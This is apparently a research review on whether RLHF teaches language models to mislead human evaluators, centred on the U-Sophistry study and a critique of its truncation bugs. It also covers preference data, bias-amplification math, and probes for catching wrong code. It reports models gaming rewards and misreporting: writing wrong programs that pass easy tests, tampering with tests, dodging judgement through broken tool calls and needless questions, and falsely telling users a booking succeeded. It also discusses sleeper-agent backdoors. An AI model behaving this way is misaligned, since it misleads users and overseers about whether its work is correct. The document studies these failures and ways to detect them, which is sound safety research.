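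These results make it credible that reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim for whatever its grader will reward. They are much weaker evidence about Wen and colleagues' model in the programming study. Højmark and colleagues supplied the beliefs about the grader, whereas Wen and colleagues' model would have had to infer evaluators' habits from its rewards, without being told about the evaluators. It was also far smaller and trained on only 2,165 problems. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and fine-tuning on invented documents may change more than the intended belief.

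A closer parallel is Anthropic's report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. If such a model passed tests written by evaluators with predictable habits, prediction would be a more plausible explanation than it is for the 2024 model.

### How to separate prediction from selection

As a first experiment, researchers could skip the training and have the initial model write programs for each problem until one passed the two simplest tests, then show that program to evaluators. If these programs misled people as often as the trained model's did, selection alone could explain the result. If they misled people less often, training must have added something, though that might be tangled code rather than an ability to predict the evaluators' tests.

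The evaluators' tests would allow a more direct check. For each one, researchers could generate another test of the same length that the same share of the initial model's programs passed. Suppose 60% of those programs pass each kind of test. If 80% of the trained model's programs pass each kind, the gain is explained by how easy the tests are. If 80% pass the human tests but only 65% pass the generated ones, the model has become better at something particular to tests that people write. It could still have learned this from similar-looking tests that were rewarded, without any expectation about a judge.

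To show anticipation in the strict sense, researchers would have to change the model's beliefs, as in Højmark and colleagues' method. They could give two copies of the trained model invented documents about how people check programs. In one copy's documents, evaluators would try the smallest inputs a problem allows, and the program's eventual users would care about large ones. The other copy's documents would reverse these roles, so that both sets drew equal attention to each kind of input. Both copies would then solve the same new problems.

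If selection alone explains the behavior, the two copies should handle the smallest inputs equally well. If the model anticipates the evaluators' tests, it should handle those inputs better when it believes that evaluators will try them. To show that RLHF taught this, the difference would also have to be larger for the trained model than for the initial one. A null result would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model may only mean that the documents failed to change its behavior.

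## The dispute over whether the behaviour was unintended

Wen and colleagues also claim that nobody meant the trained model to mislead people. They call such behaviour unintended sophistry, or U-Sophistry. Intended sophistry, or I-Sophistry, is misleading behaviour that researchers bring about on purpose, usually to study it.

### How Wen and colleagues tell the two apart

A model's behaviour counts as unintended sophistry only if it misleads human evaluators and the developers did not deliberately guide the model towards anything undesirable. The reward, fine-tuning data and prompts they used must all be innocuous.

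According to Wen and colleagues, earlier experiments on misleading models broke at least one of these conditions. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to deceive people and measured the effect on them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues used flawed rewards that steered a model towards known misbehaviour, such as flattery. By contrast, Wen and colleagues describe their own methods as "standard, innocuous practices".

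This test considers both what the developers were trying to do and how standard their methods were. The two criteria usually give the same result, but a bug can make them give different results. A developer who accidentally cuts off most of every prompt does not intend the model to mislead anyone, but is not following standard practice either.

Later researchers have relied on both answers. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards shape a model's behaviour, treats the result as an illusion of progress "inherent in standard RLHF pipelines", a claim about ordinary methods. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026), published almost a year after a detailed critique of the experiments, makes a claim about aims when it cites the study as showing that models learn to mislead evaluators "without being trained to".

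### The critique and its dates

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training code may explain much of the misleading behaviour. They write that, if so, the original study belongs with the experiments on intended sophistry.

Fluri started the work in 2024 as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The group wanted to repeat the study's experiments with AI feedback instead of human feedback, and had no plan to criticise it. When they reran the question-answering half, their trained models chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases. This odd result led the group to inspect the code.

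They contacted the study's first author in late 2024 and again in June 2025, and published the forum version on LessWrong on 1 December 2025. They also submitted the critique to the blogpost track of the machine learning conference ICLR. According to ICLR's *Call For Blogposts*, the track welcomes posts on the shortcomings of past work and on reproducibility. Submissions were due by 7 December 2025, and decisions were due on 21 February 2026. The critique became a poster at the conference, scheduled for 23 to 27 April in Rio de Janeiro (Google, 2026).

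In the forum version of their critique, the critics call their experimental evidence "not comprehensive". In the conference version, they call it partial but add that the bugs alone are enough to threaten the study's conclusions. The conference version also leaves out a reply from Wen and colleagues that the forum version includes.

### The missing stories in the question-answering half

The critics' main experiment concerns the half of the study in which a model reads a story, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to roughly a tenth of that. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question. It classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as insufficient.

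The reward model had even less information. Its input was the question, the two answers and the language model's argument, but not the story, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The language model usually could not find the correct answer, but training could still reward its arguments for sounding convincing.

The critics first reproduced the original pattern, in which the training reward rises while accuracy falls slightly. They then gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model. Because this required a model that could process longer texts, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts, for instance to ask the model to reason before answering. Finally, they ran an ablation, undoing one change to measure its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but went back to shortened stories and a reward model that was not given the story.

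| Training set-up | Whole story available | Accuracy before and after training | Training reward up, accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with Llama 2 | No | About 52%, then about 50% | Yes |
| Repaired, with Llama 3.1 and new prompts | Yes | 49%, then 72% | No |
| Ablation, with Llama 3.1 and new prompts | No | Stays close to guessing (50%) | No |

Giving the model the whole story clearly made it much more accurate, since it could then earn reward by answering correctly.

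The ablation complicates the critics' claim that the reward hacking they reproduced was "entirely due to" the missing information. The information was missing again in the ablation, but the hacking did not return, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. This is possibly because the new prompts describe an automatic check that marks whether each quotation really comes from the story. If that check remained in the ablation, the reward model had some evidence of honesty even without the story. The critics did not test the model and the prompts separately. They argue that the original result is fragile whichever was responsible, and this conclusion is better supported than the one about missing information.

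The critics count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, whereas Wen and colleagues look for approval that rises out of proportion to correctness. If the training reward rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed close to guessing, the run could still count as reward hacking by the second criterion. The critics did not repeat the human study, so they cannot tell whether the new arguments would have misled people more. They also reran only one of the two question-answering set-ups, the one with a reward model trained on general chat preferences. They expect the other to have the same faults, because its reward model was not given the stories either.

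### What the rerun implies for code

The rerun weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, because one of the study's main examples disappeared under more realistic training. It also undercuts *The Policy Cliff*, which takes its figures of a 9.4-point rise in approval and a 1.8-point fall in correctness from that example.

In the repaired question-answering experiment, the reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones much better than before, but this result is much less informative about the programming half. The programming reward depended on whether a program passed two tests, which was an incomplete check but involved no guessing. Giving the model a full problem description could help it write correct programs, but a wrong program that passed both tests would still earn the same reward as a correct one. The equivalent repair for code would be to add tests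 to the reward.

Under the critics' narrower definition, the programming result would not count as reward hacking even without any repair, because correctness rose slightly. Their finding that hacking "disappears" therefore cannot apply to code without a different measure.

### Cut-off prompts and short outputs

Truncation also affected the programming half. The published settings allowed 768 tokens for the prompt and output combined and reserved 384 for the output, leaving 384 for the prompt. Chandna and colleagues added an end marker to each problem description, cut the text to 384 tokens and found that the marker was lost in roughly 30% of cases. Their summary gives about 35%, possibly because that figure covers "the programming problem and its tests", while the check covered only the description.

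They suggest two ways in which these limits could have made programs more misleading. A program that needs more than 384 tokens will be incomplete and will probably fail its tests, so the model may learn to write denser code. And a model given only part of a problem may write more complicated code to cover cases that the missing part might mention. Either could help explain why the trained model's programs were harder to read.

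The critics did not retrain the programming model, so both suggestions are untested. They write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of the effect on code.

The programs printed in the study give the first suggestion mixed support. The trained model used fewer helper functions, which can save tokens. But its programs for the words in a text and for the parallel lines have about twice as many lines as the initial model's. They also contain the pointless branches described earlier, which pressure to save tokens would favour removing. Two programs are weak evidence, but these look more like confused code than code shortened to save tokens.

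Cut-off prompts may also have influenced training less than one would expect from their number. The end of a contest problem often specifies the input format, and a program that reads its input wrongly will usually fail even easy tests. The model learns little from a problem when all its programs fail. But where the missing text contained only a limit or a special case, a wrong program could still pass the easy tests, and training would reward the model for it.

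The false positive rate rose much less in the control model, which was trained on all the original tests. That model presumably had the same limits on prompts and outputs, since Wen and colleagues mention no difference. The limits alone therefore do not seem to produce the full effect, though they may have increased the effect of the weak reward.

Retraining the model with complete prompts, longer outputs and the same two-test rule would show how much the length limits contributed to the tangled code. An easier check would use the trained programming model, which Wen (2024) released as *MisleadLM-code*. Researchers could compare its programs for problems that fit within 384 tokens with those for longer problems. If only the programs for longer problems were unusually tangled, the cut-off prompts would be a likely cause. If both kinds were tangled, the cause would remain unclear, because a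 pattern learned on long problems could spread to short ones.

### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues answered in the forum version that they had used flawed rewards by design, to study what happens when RLHF relies on flawed supervision. For code they used a rule with known, fixed flaws, and for question answering they used reward models trained on people's imperfect judgements. They describe the result as a model organism, a model that researchers create with a particular problem so that they can study it.

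They write that they did not intend for the model to deceive people. They never prompted it to deceive or fine-tuned it on examples of deception, and their rewards did not explicitly favour deception. They also consider the flaws in the rewards different enough from the weaknesses of real evaluators to call the effect on evaluators unintended.

They add that a hackable reward should not automatically make the resulting misbehaviour intended, since automatic measures such as ROUGE and reward models trained on human preferences are hackable too. This point is strong because Skalse and colleagues' proof implies that almost any useful stand-in for the real goal is hackable. If a hackable reward were enough to show intent, almost no misbehaviour would count as unintended.

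Wen and colleagues respond to the objection about realism by saying that truncation is common in popular training software, including the library they used. Leading laboratories may be able to afford to train on long texts, but many other companies may not. They withheld the story from the reward model in one question-answering set-up because people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer. Earlier research on supervising models had also used judges who could not read the whole text.

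Chandna and colleagues object that judges in that earlier research had other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations. The evaluators in the human study had three minutes to consult the story itself. In this respect, the reward model had less information than the evaluators it substituted for.

The critics slightly overstate their case when they also write that the paper never mentions the missing stories. A table in the paper's appendix lists the input to that reward model as the question, the answer options and the model's argument. But the table also omits the story from the input to the model being trained, which did see part of it, so a reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

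Wen and colleagues say the behaviour "naturally emerges" from standard practice, and they distinguish their work from research that induces bad behaviour on purpose. Calling the flaws deliberate weakens that distinction, because a model organism with flaws built into its reward is closer to such research than their paper suggests. If the truncation was instead an accident, the behaviour was certainly unplanned, but an experiment with a serious bug is poor evidence about standard practice.

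### Where the two sides agree

The critics accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they question how far the study shows this for feedback from annotators, whom developers hire to judge outputs. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper on overseers who see only part of what a model does, cites the study as showing the effect "in some settings". The critics could largely accept that wording for the original experiments, although they would call the settings unrealistic.

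Wen and colleagues concede that the line between intended and unintended behaviour is debatable. They call intentionality "a spectrum" but still claim that the model illustrates unintended behaviour. They also agree that researchers should study how details such as truncation affect whether models mislead people.

### What was planned in the programming experiment

The programming experiment's data (correct solutions) and prompts (contest problems) were innocuous by the standard Wen and colleagues set. Its reward is harder to classify because it was based on only two of the available tests, and a developer who wanted correct programs would have used them all.

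The reward was therefore weak by design, and training on it predictably favoured programs that pass easy tests and fail harder ones. Denison and colleagues also used deliberately flawed rewards, but theirs steered the model towards misbehaviour chosen in advance, whereas Wen and colleagues chose their rule to resemble the way people check programs.

The unplanned part was that the effect carried over to real people, who wrote their own tests and could read the code. They caught the trained model's wrong programs less often than the initial model's.

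Although the carry-over was unplanned, Wen and colleagues predicted it before they ran the study. The better a rule imitates evaluators, the less surprising it is when programs that satisfy the rule also satisfy people.

The behaviour was unintended in the sense that nobody trained or told the model to mislead evaluators. The experiment supports the claim that if a model's reward depends on a few easy tests, people who rely on similar tests will accept more of its wrong programs. How often that condition holds depends on what real human feedback rewards. The experiment does not show that the behaviour arises from standard practice, because developers do not normally discard most of their tests.

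## Whether real preference labels would teach the same thing

Wen and colleagues trained their programming model without preference labels. Their result therefore extends to ordinary RLHF for code only if training on people's labels would have much the same effect. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. When people label programs, their choices depend on the few tests they run.
2. A reward model trained on those labels gives high scores to programs that would pass such tests.
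3. Optimising against that reward model makes wrong programs that pass such tests more common.
4. These programs also pass the tests of people who had no part in the training.

### What people check when they can run the code

*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that collects people's preferences between programs. A visitor asks for a program, and two anonymous models each write one. The site runs both and shows the results side by side. The visitor can use the running programs, edit their code, and then vote for one, for a tie or for "both bad". Over five months the site recorded 14,123 conversations with ten models. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, leaving out conversations with only one request and those in which no code ran.

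Most visitors checked the programs quickly. Of the 5,557 recorded sessions in which someone used a running program, such as a web page or a game, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. One visitor, who had asked for an event planner, ran a happy-path test by filling in a date, a time, a video link and a placeholder name to see whether the form worked.

The first premise therefore looks sound for interactive programs. Contest problems are different, and only 22.8% of requests fell into the closest category, problem solving. For some of those, visitors may not have chosen any tests. The site instructed the models to write programs in C, C++, Go, Java and Rust that take no user input, contain example test cases and print the results. Unless visitors edited the code, they saw only the model's own tests. A model trained on such votes would not have to write code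 that passes other people's tests, because it could choose examples that its own program gets right.

Two experienced programmers judged 470 of the comparisons again, with ten minutes for each. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, so the votes are far from arbitrary. But people who try the same easy inputs will also agree when they are all wrong. Zhuo and colleagues do not check the votes against a larger set of tests, so their data cannot show how often voters preferred a wrong program to a correct one.

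### What a reward model could learn from the votes

Zhuo and colleagues also asked 15 language models to predict whether each vote went to the first program, the second or a tie. When the models saw only the code, the best one matched 59.7% of the votes. When they also saw error logs, printed output and screenshots, the best matched 66.2%. These execution results helped 13 of the 15 models and made the other two worse by 8 to 11 points. The experiment had no comparison group of people who voted without running the code, so it doesn't show how running the code affects people's votes.

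The judges were general models following written instructions and were not trained on the votes, so they are only indirect evidence about the second premise, but they point to a difficulty. A reward model that reads code without running it has to predict whether the program would pass a test. It may reward features that often accompany working programs, such as a tidy layout, instead of whether the program works. Screenshots only partly solve this because they showed each program as it first opened, and a program that breaks at the second click would look fine. The two-test rule avoided this problem because it ran every program.

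Comparisons also carry less information about tests as a model improves. If 55% of a model's programs pass an evaluator's tests, exactly one program passes in about half of random pairs, and the evaluator can choose on that basis. If 99% pass, this happens in only 2% of pairs, and the evaluator has to judge the rest on some other basis.

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, give some idea of what else people value. They collected 30 instructions that software can check, such as a maximum line length or a maximum number of branches in each function. They measured how well 31 models followed such instructions and how often the models' programs were correct. They then compared these results with the models' ratings on LMArena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, which rest on more than 800,000 votes about code. For each model they calculated:

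combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × correctness

On everyday programming tasks, the combined score correlated best with the ratings when α was 0.4 or 0.7, depending on the type of correlation. The best mix was similar for contest problems. On its own, instruction following correlated better with the ratings than correctness did on everyday tasks, but worse on contest problems.

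The best mix could not have done worse than either measure alone, because α = 0 and α = 1 were among the options. The evidence is therefore the size of the improvement, which Zhong and colleagues call a clear margin. The correlation is also between models, so it does not explain individual votes. Still, if voters do value short functions with few branches, real labels would discourage the tangled code that Wen and colleagues observed. The resulting programs might be wrong but tidy, which would make their errors easier to find by reading.

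Votes are a blunt instrument for detecting such changes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that 41% of the pairs of models in BigCodeArena were nearly tied, with each model winning between 40% and 60% of the decided votes. (Lee counts 66 pairs, but ten models make only 45, so the exact share is uncertain.) If one model's true win rate is 50% plus a margin *d*, the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

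votes needed = 2.63 / *d*²

For a win rate of 55%, which is typical of the near ties, that is about 1,050 votes, while BigCodeArena has about 105 per pair of models. Single votes need not be noisy in a near tie, since each model could clearly win half the comparisons. But a developer who relied on a few hundred votes could easily miss a small loss of quality.

### When optimisation amplifies a bias

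The third premise has a mathematical answer under idealised conditions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study why training on human preferences can make models agree more with users' false beliefs, but their main theorem covers any property of an answer. They assume that training finds the best possible balance between a high reward and staying close to the initial model. The probability of each answer then changes as follows:

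new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each answer has a weight, e^(β × reward), and answers with larger weights gain at the expense of the others. Let *p* be the share of answers that have some property before training, *m*₁ the average weight of those answers, and *m*₀ the average weight of all the others. Then

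change in the share = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / Z

The property becomes more common exactly when answers with it have a larger average weight than answers without it. If the optimisation is weak, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough to tell whether this will happen. If the model never produces answers with the property (*p* = 0), this kind of training won't introduce them, because it only reweights what the model already does.

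Let the property be "passes easy tests but is wrong". Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 35% of a model's programs are correct, 20% are wrong but pass easy tests, and 45% fail easy tests. Under the two-test rule, all programs that pass get the same reward. If they have a weight of 3 and the failures have a weight of 1, then *m*₁ is 3, *m*₀ is 1.875 and Z is 2.1. The share of programs that are wrong but pass easy tests therefore rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.125 / 2.1, or about 9 percentage points.

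Real labels might differ by slightly favouring correct programs, because some evaluators catch the hidden errors. In that case, correct programs have a weight of 4 in the table. Strong optimisation means a β four times as large, which raises every weight to its fourth power.

| Reward and optimisation | Correct | Wrong, pass easy tests | Fail easy tests | Share of wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
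| Before training | 35% | 20% | 45% | 31% |
| Two-test rule, weak | 50% | 29% | 21% | 57% |
| Two-test rule, strong | 63% | 36% | 1% | 97% |
| Labels with a slight advantage for correct programs, weak | 57% | 24% | 18% | 57% |
| Labels with a slight advantage for correct programs, strong | 84% | 15% | 0.4% | 97% |

The last column is the same for both rewards because it compares wrong programs only with one another, so an advantage for correct programs does not affect it. For an evaluator who approves whatever passes easy tests, this column is the false positive rate. Real labels should therefore raise that rate if people prefer wrong programs that pass their tests to wrong programs that fail them, as they almost certainly do.

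When the reward is the two-test rule, 36% of passing programs are wrong however strong the optimisation, because correct and wrong ones become more common by the same factor. When the reward comes from the labels, this falls to 15%. Training on real labels could therefore raise the false positive rate while making a passing program more likely to be correct. The outcome for users depends on whether the labels help distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that pass.

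Shapira and colleagues also work out when a reward model will learn a bias from comparisons. Let *P* be the probability that people prefer an answer with the property to an answer without it. If the reward model fits people's choices perfectly, it gives answers with the property a higher average reward exactly when the average of ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) over all such pairs is positive. Suppose wrong programs win 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth. They win 54% of the votes overall, but the average is slightly negative, so they get a lower average reward. A few blatant failures can therefore outweigh many narrow wins, but errors that no voter discovers don't cause such losses.

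The theorems assume unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and the supporting experiments use factual questions, not code. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score answers to users who stated a false belief. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

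### Whether new evaluators would be misled

A direct test of the fourth premise would be to train a code model on human labels and then ask new people to test its programs. Zhuo, Zhong, Shapira and their colleagues did not do this, and Wen and colleagues ran a comparable test only for question answering. In that test, approval rose while correctness fell slightly, but the missing stories make the result hard to interpret.

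The premise is still plausible, since people tend to write similar tests. What the model learns may even transfer more easily with real labels than with the two-test rule, because people would provide both the labels and the final verdicts. The reward model between them is the part most likely to fail, since it might have quirks that no evaluator shares.

### Feedback from people using the product

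Developers can give annotators instructions, tools and time, whereas users rate answers to their own requests quickly, often with a single click. Users may know better than an annotator what the program is for, and they can discover a fault weeks later, but by then they have already given their feedback. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the request also labels the answers. Something similar could happen with code if users test only the cases they had in mind when they wrote the request.

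*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, and the chatbot learned to give it to those users while behaving well with the rest.

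A hidden bug resembles the failed booking because in both cases the user rates the result before its consequences appear. The comparison is limited because the users in the booking case were simulated and none asked for code.

Companies now train coding models on real users' choices. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that they train Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject, and that it handles over 400 million requests a day. According to Plushcap's *September 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of company blogs, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly stopped offering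 ones they would reject.

A user's acceptance of a suggestion is very weak evidence that the code would pass tests. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this training in which a suggestion counts as rejected unless the user presses the Tab key within ten seconds. Nobody can test much in that time, so the first premise fails for this kind of feedback, and the label depends on how the code looks. Training on these labels rewards a model even less for handling unusual inputs correctly.

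Cursor uses slower signals for Composer, its agent for larger programming jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes releasing versions of the model to users and turning their responses into rewards. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than a quick click because the user has had time to run it, but an edit with a bug that nobody has triggered yet also stays.

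The same summary reports two kinds of reward hacking. The model learned to make broken tool calls, which avoided a negative reward, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both let it avoid being judged on its code. This is firm evidence that models exploit rewards from real users of a coding product, but not that they learn to write incorrect programs that pass users' tests.

### Tests in place of labels

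To judge whether code is correct, developers have largely replaced preference labels with tests. Zhong and colleagues call the share of programs that pass their tests a dominant reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Cursor uses both preference labels and tests for Composer. To train Composer 2.5, it had an agent remove a feature from a working project, then rewarded the model for rebuilding the feature so that the project's tests passed again. The company reports that training on many such tasks can cause unexpected reward hacking.

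With this change, the hurried evaluator no longer plays a part in training for correctness, and the first two premises no longer apply. The change also makes tampering possible. *The Policy Cliff* recounts how versions of OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper when the reward depended only on whether tests passed, with attempts reaching nearly 80%. A stricter grader that penalised tampering prevented it.

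Tests also leave out much of what voters care about. *The Policy Cliff* cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on correct answers to math problems raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 14% to 28%. The share of answers that followed every instruction about form fell from 16% to 10%. Preference labels are therefore still useful for qualities such as readability, design and adherence to instructions, even where tests are used to judge correctness.

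The shift makes the 2024 programming experiment more relevant in one respect. Its two-test rule is far weaker than a normal set of tests, but it is closer to current rewards for code than a model of human preferences would be. With such rewards, an evaluator who tries a few short, ordinary inputs may mostly repeat the kinds of checks already used in training.

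## Detecting wrong programs that pass

If training has favoured programs that pass short, ordinary tests, catching the remaining errors requires other evidence. One possible source is the model's internal state. If part of that state indicates that a program is wrong, a detector could use that signal however convincing the program looks.

### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict a property of the text or of what the model will do next.

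MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, tried probes on the backdoored models that Hubinger and colleagues had built. One of these models writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with a security hole if it gives 2024. The probe takes five steps:

1. Write two short texts in which someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
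2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction.
4. Record the activations at the last token of a new prompt, multiply each number by the matching number in the direction, and add up the products.
5. Treat a high total as a warning that the model will write vulnerable code.

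Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 4 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) scores 1 × 2 − 3 × 1 = −1, so the first is more suspicious. Real models have thousands of activations per layer.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. This probe reached 99.3%, where guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

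Wen and colleagues applied a similar method to their trained programming model. They replaced the subtraction with a small neural network and tried many settings, including different layers. Even with the best settings, they found the probe "not much better than random guessing" on this model, although it still worked well on the backdoored one.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concludes that unintended misleading behaviour can be inherently different from behaviour that researchers plant. But the paper also describes the original probe's 99.3% as success at detecting incorrect programs. That probe read only the prompt, not a program, and predicted whether the backdoor would be triggered. In the backdoored model, the difference between prompts that trigger the backdoor and prompts that don't dominates the activations so strongly that the best of 1,000 random directions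 reached 95.3%. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that this might be an artefact of how the backdoor was inserted.

Another explanation for the failure is that the trained model does not represent its wrong programs as wrong. A backdoored model has two ways of answering and a cue that switches between them. If training only made certain faulty programs more common, the trained model has no such switch. Its faulty programs may then be its best attempts, in which case there is no concealment for a probe to detect.

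The signal could also exist in a form that this probe missed. Wen and colleagues do not say which examples they used to train the small network. If they used only the question about being helpful, the result shows that a direction for unhelpfulness does not identify buggy code, which is much less surprising than finding no signal at all.

### Whether models represent their own errors

Newer probes learn directly from programs labelled correct or incorrect. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained one on a four-billion-parameter model's attempts at 444 contest problems. The probe predicted whether the program would pass with an AUROC of 88%, using activations from before the model wrote any tokens. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 66%.

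A probe that can predict, before the model writes a program, whether the program will be wrong may only be detecting hard problems. Suppose a model gets 9 of 10 programs right on an easy problem and 1 of 10 on a hard one, and a probe gives all programs for the hard problem the same high score and all programs for the easy one the same low score. Of the 100 possible pairs of a wrong and a right program, the probe ranks 81 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and 18 are ties. Its AUROC, which counts each tie as half, is 90%, but it cannot distinguish right programs from wrong ones for the same problem.

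In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) measured both abilities. They sampled ten programs per problem from each of two models and trained probes on activations from three points.

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder-30B, all programs | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same problem | gpt-oss-20b, all programs | gpt-oss-20b, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
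| End of the problem, before any code | 89% | 51% | 72% | 52% |
| End of the finished program | 90% | 62% | 86% | 78% |
| A separate request to judge the program | 89% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

For Qwen3-Coder, nearly all the probes' apparent skill came from recognising hard problems. The probes on gpt-oss detected something about individual programs, but their same-problem scores fell to about 61% or 62% when Campos and colleagues trained them on one programming language and tested them on another. Such probes could help decide which problems need careful checking, but they are a poor basis for accepting a particular program.

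*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) also found that probes could distinguish passing from failing code in six diffusion models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. The probes did not consistently outperform the models' own confidence.

Detection works much better when the model takes an overt shortcut. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to take shortcuts on contest problems, such as rewriting tests or printing stored answers. A detector that combined the model's activations with features of the finished files separated shortcuts from other attempts at the same problem with an AUROC of 99.7%. However, their labels group a program that has a hidden bug but takes no shortcut with the other attempts, so even a perfect detector of this kind would not flag it.

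Context can change what a model represents. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a median AUROC of about 91% for lie-detecting probes on eight models trained to conceal something. One probe missed a model's denials that it had a hidden goal, but there was evidence that the model did not represent itself as having the goal in that setting. Once the model's context included an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe detected the denials with an AUROC of 93%. This supports the idea that a probe can miss a false statement because the model does not recognise it as false.

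Training can also change what a model represents. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded models for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. The models became better at judging whether a solution was correct before they began exploiting the loopholes often. Between these two changes, they produced more of what Beigi and colleagues call narrow-honest solutions, which pass at least 80% of the flawed tests but only 10% to 80% of the full set. The trained model's programs in the human study resemble these more than the later exploits. Its training may have stopped at a stage where its wrong programs passed but it had not learned much about why.

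None of these experiments isolates wrong programs that pass easy tests. Campos and colleagues, for example, also count programs that crash immediately, which may be easier to recognise. A direct experiment would keep only programs that pass the two simplest tests and measure how well a probe separates right from wrong programs for the same problem. Scores near 50% from several kinds of probe would suggest that there is no difference for a probe to detect.

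### Choosing an input on which programs disagree

An evaluator can also make a short test more informative by letting a computer choose the input. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell et al., 2022) introduced a method called APEL that does this for database queries. A language model writes many candidate queries for a request. APEL generates large random databases, looks for one on which the candidates give different answers, and deletes records until the database is small enough for a person to follow. The person sees the request, the database and the different outputs, then picks the right output without reading any code.

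APEL then updates the probability that each candidate is correct:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of the person's answer if that candidate is correct

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The best question is the one expected to reduce uncertainty about the candidates the most. An input on which all the candidates agree does not reduce it.

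In the cinema ticket problem, the shortest queues that expose the faulty program have seven customers, and an evaluator is unlikely to think of one. A computer can run the correct program and the faulty one on all 3,279 queues of up to seven customers almost instantly. It can then display the queue 25 25 25 25 50 100 50, and the evaluator can work out whether the clerk can serve everyone.

The evaluator works through the change and answers YES. Suppose the faulty program began with a probability of 60% because the model wrote it more often, and that evaluators answer such questions correctly 90% of the time. The correct program's probability rises from 40% to

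0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 86%

Searching for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs suits code from models that have learned to pass easy tests. If every candidate handles ordinary inputs correctly, their outputs agree, and the search moves on to inputs where they differ.

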